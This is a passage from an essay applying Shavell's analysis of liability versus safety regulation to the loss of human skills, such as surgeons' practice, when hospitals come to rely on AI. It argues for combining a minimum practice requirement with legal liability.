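Courts offer another way to influence behaviour without setting limits. If companies had to pay for all the harm they caused by letting skills fade, they would have a reason to prevent it, and each could choose the cheapest method. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four things that determine whether such liability works better than rules made in advance:

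- whether companies or regulators know more about the risk
- whether companies could pay for all the harm
- whether their victims would sue them
- how much each system costs to run

Companies often know more about their own work than regulators do, which favours liability. A hospital probably knows better than a ministry which of its doctors need practice. Liability may also be cheaper to run, because courts hear only cases where something has gone wrong, while inspectors have to visit careful hospitals too.

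But the threat of a lawsuit is weak if the harm could exceed everything the company owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people and firms in this position. Suppose a company can spend $1 million a year on keeping its staff in practice, which would reduce the annual chance of a $100 million disaster from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. This would prevent $1.5 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth doing. But if the company has only $40 million, it can't lose more than that in court. Practice would then save it only $600,000 a year in expected damages, so it would be better off financially without it. If the victims also had only an even chance of suing successfully, the saving would fall to $300,000.

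People would often find it hard to sue over lost human capacity. A patient could sue a hospital whose doctors could not take over from a faulty AI. But if a country ran short of surgeons because hundreds of hospitals had trained too few of them over 20 years, a patient on a waiting list could hardly prove which hospital was responsible. Some of those hospitals might have closed by then, and their former managers would have retired.

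In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell shows that rules made in advance will not set the right level of care when regulators know too little about individual risks. Liability fails too, because some companies escape lawsuits or can't pay. He finds that using both is generally better than relying on either alone.

A regulator could require a modest minimum of practice without AI and leave hospitals liable if patients were harmed because staff could not take over from the AI. The minimum would require some practice even at hospitals with too little money to fear a lawsuit. Hospitals with more to lose would have a reason to exceed it, particularly in departments where they knew the AI often failed. Neither measure would make a hospital train surgeons for the rest of the country, so the government would still have to require or pay for that training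 while there were enough surgeons able to teach.
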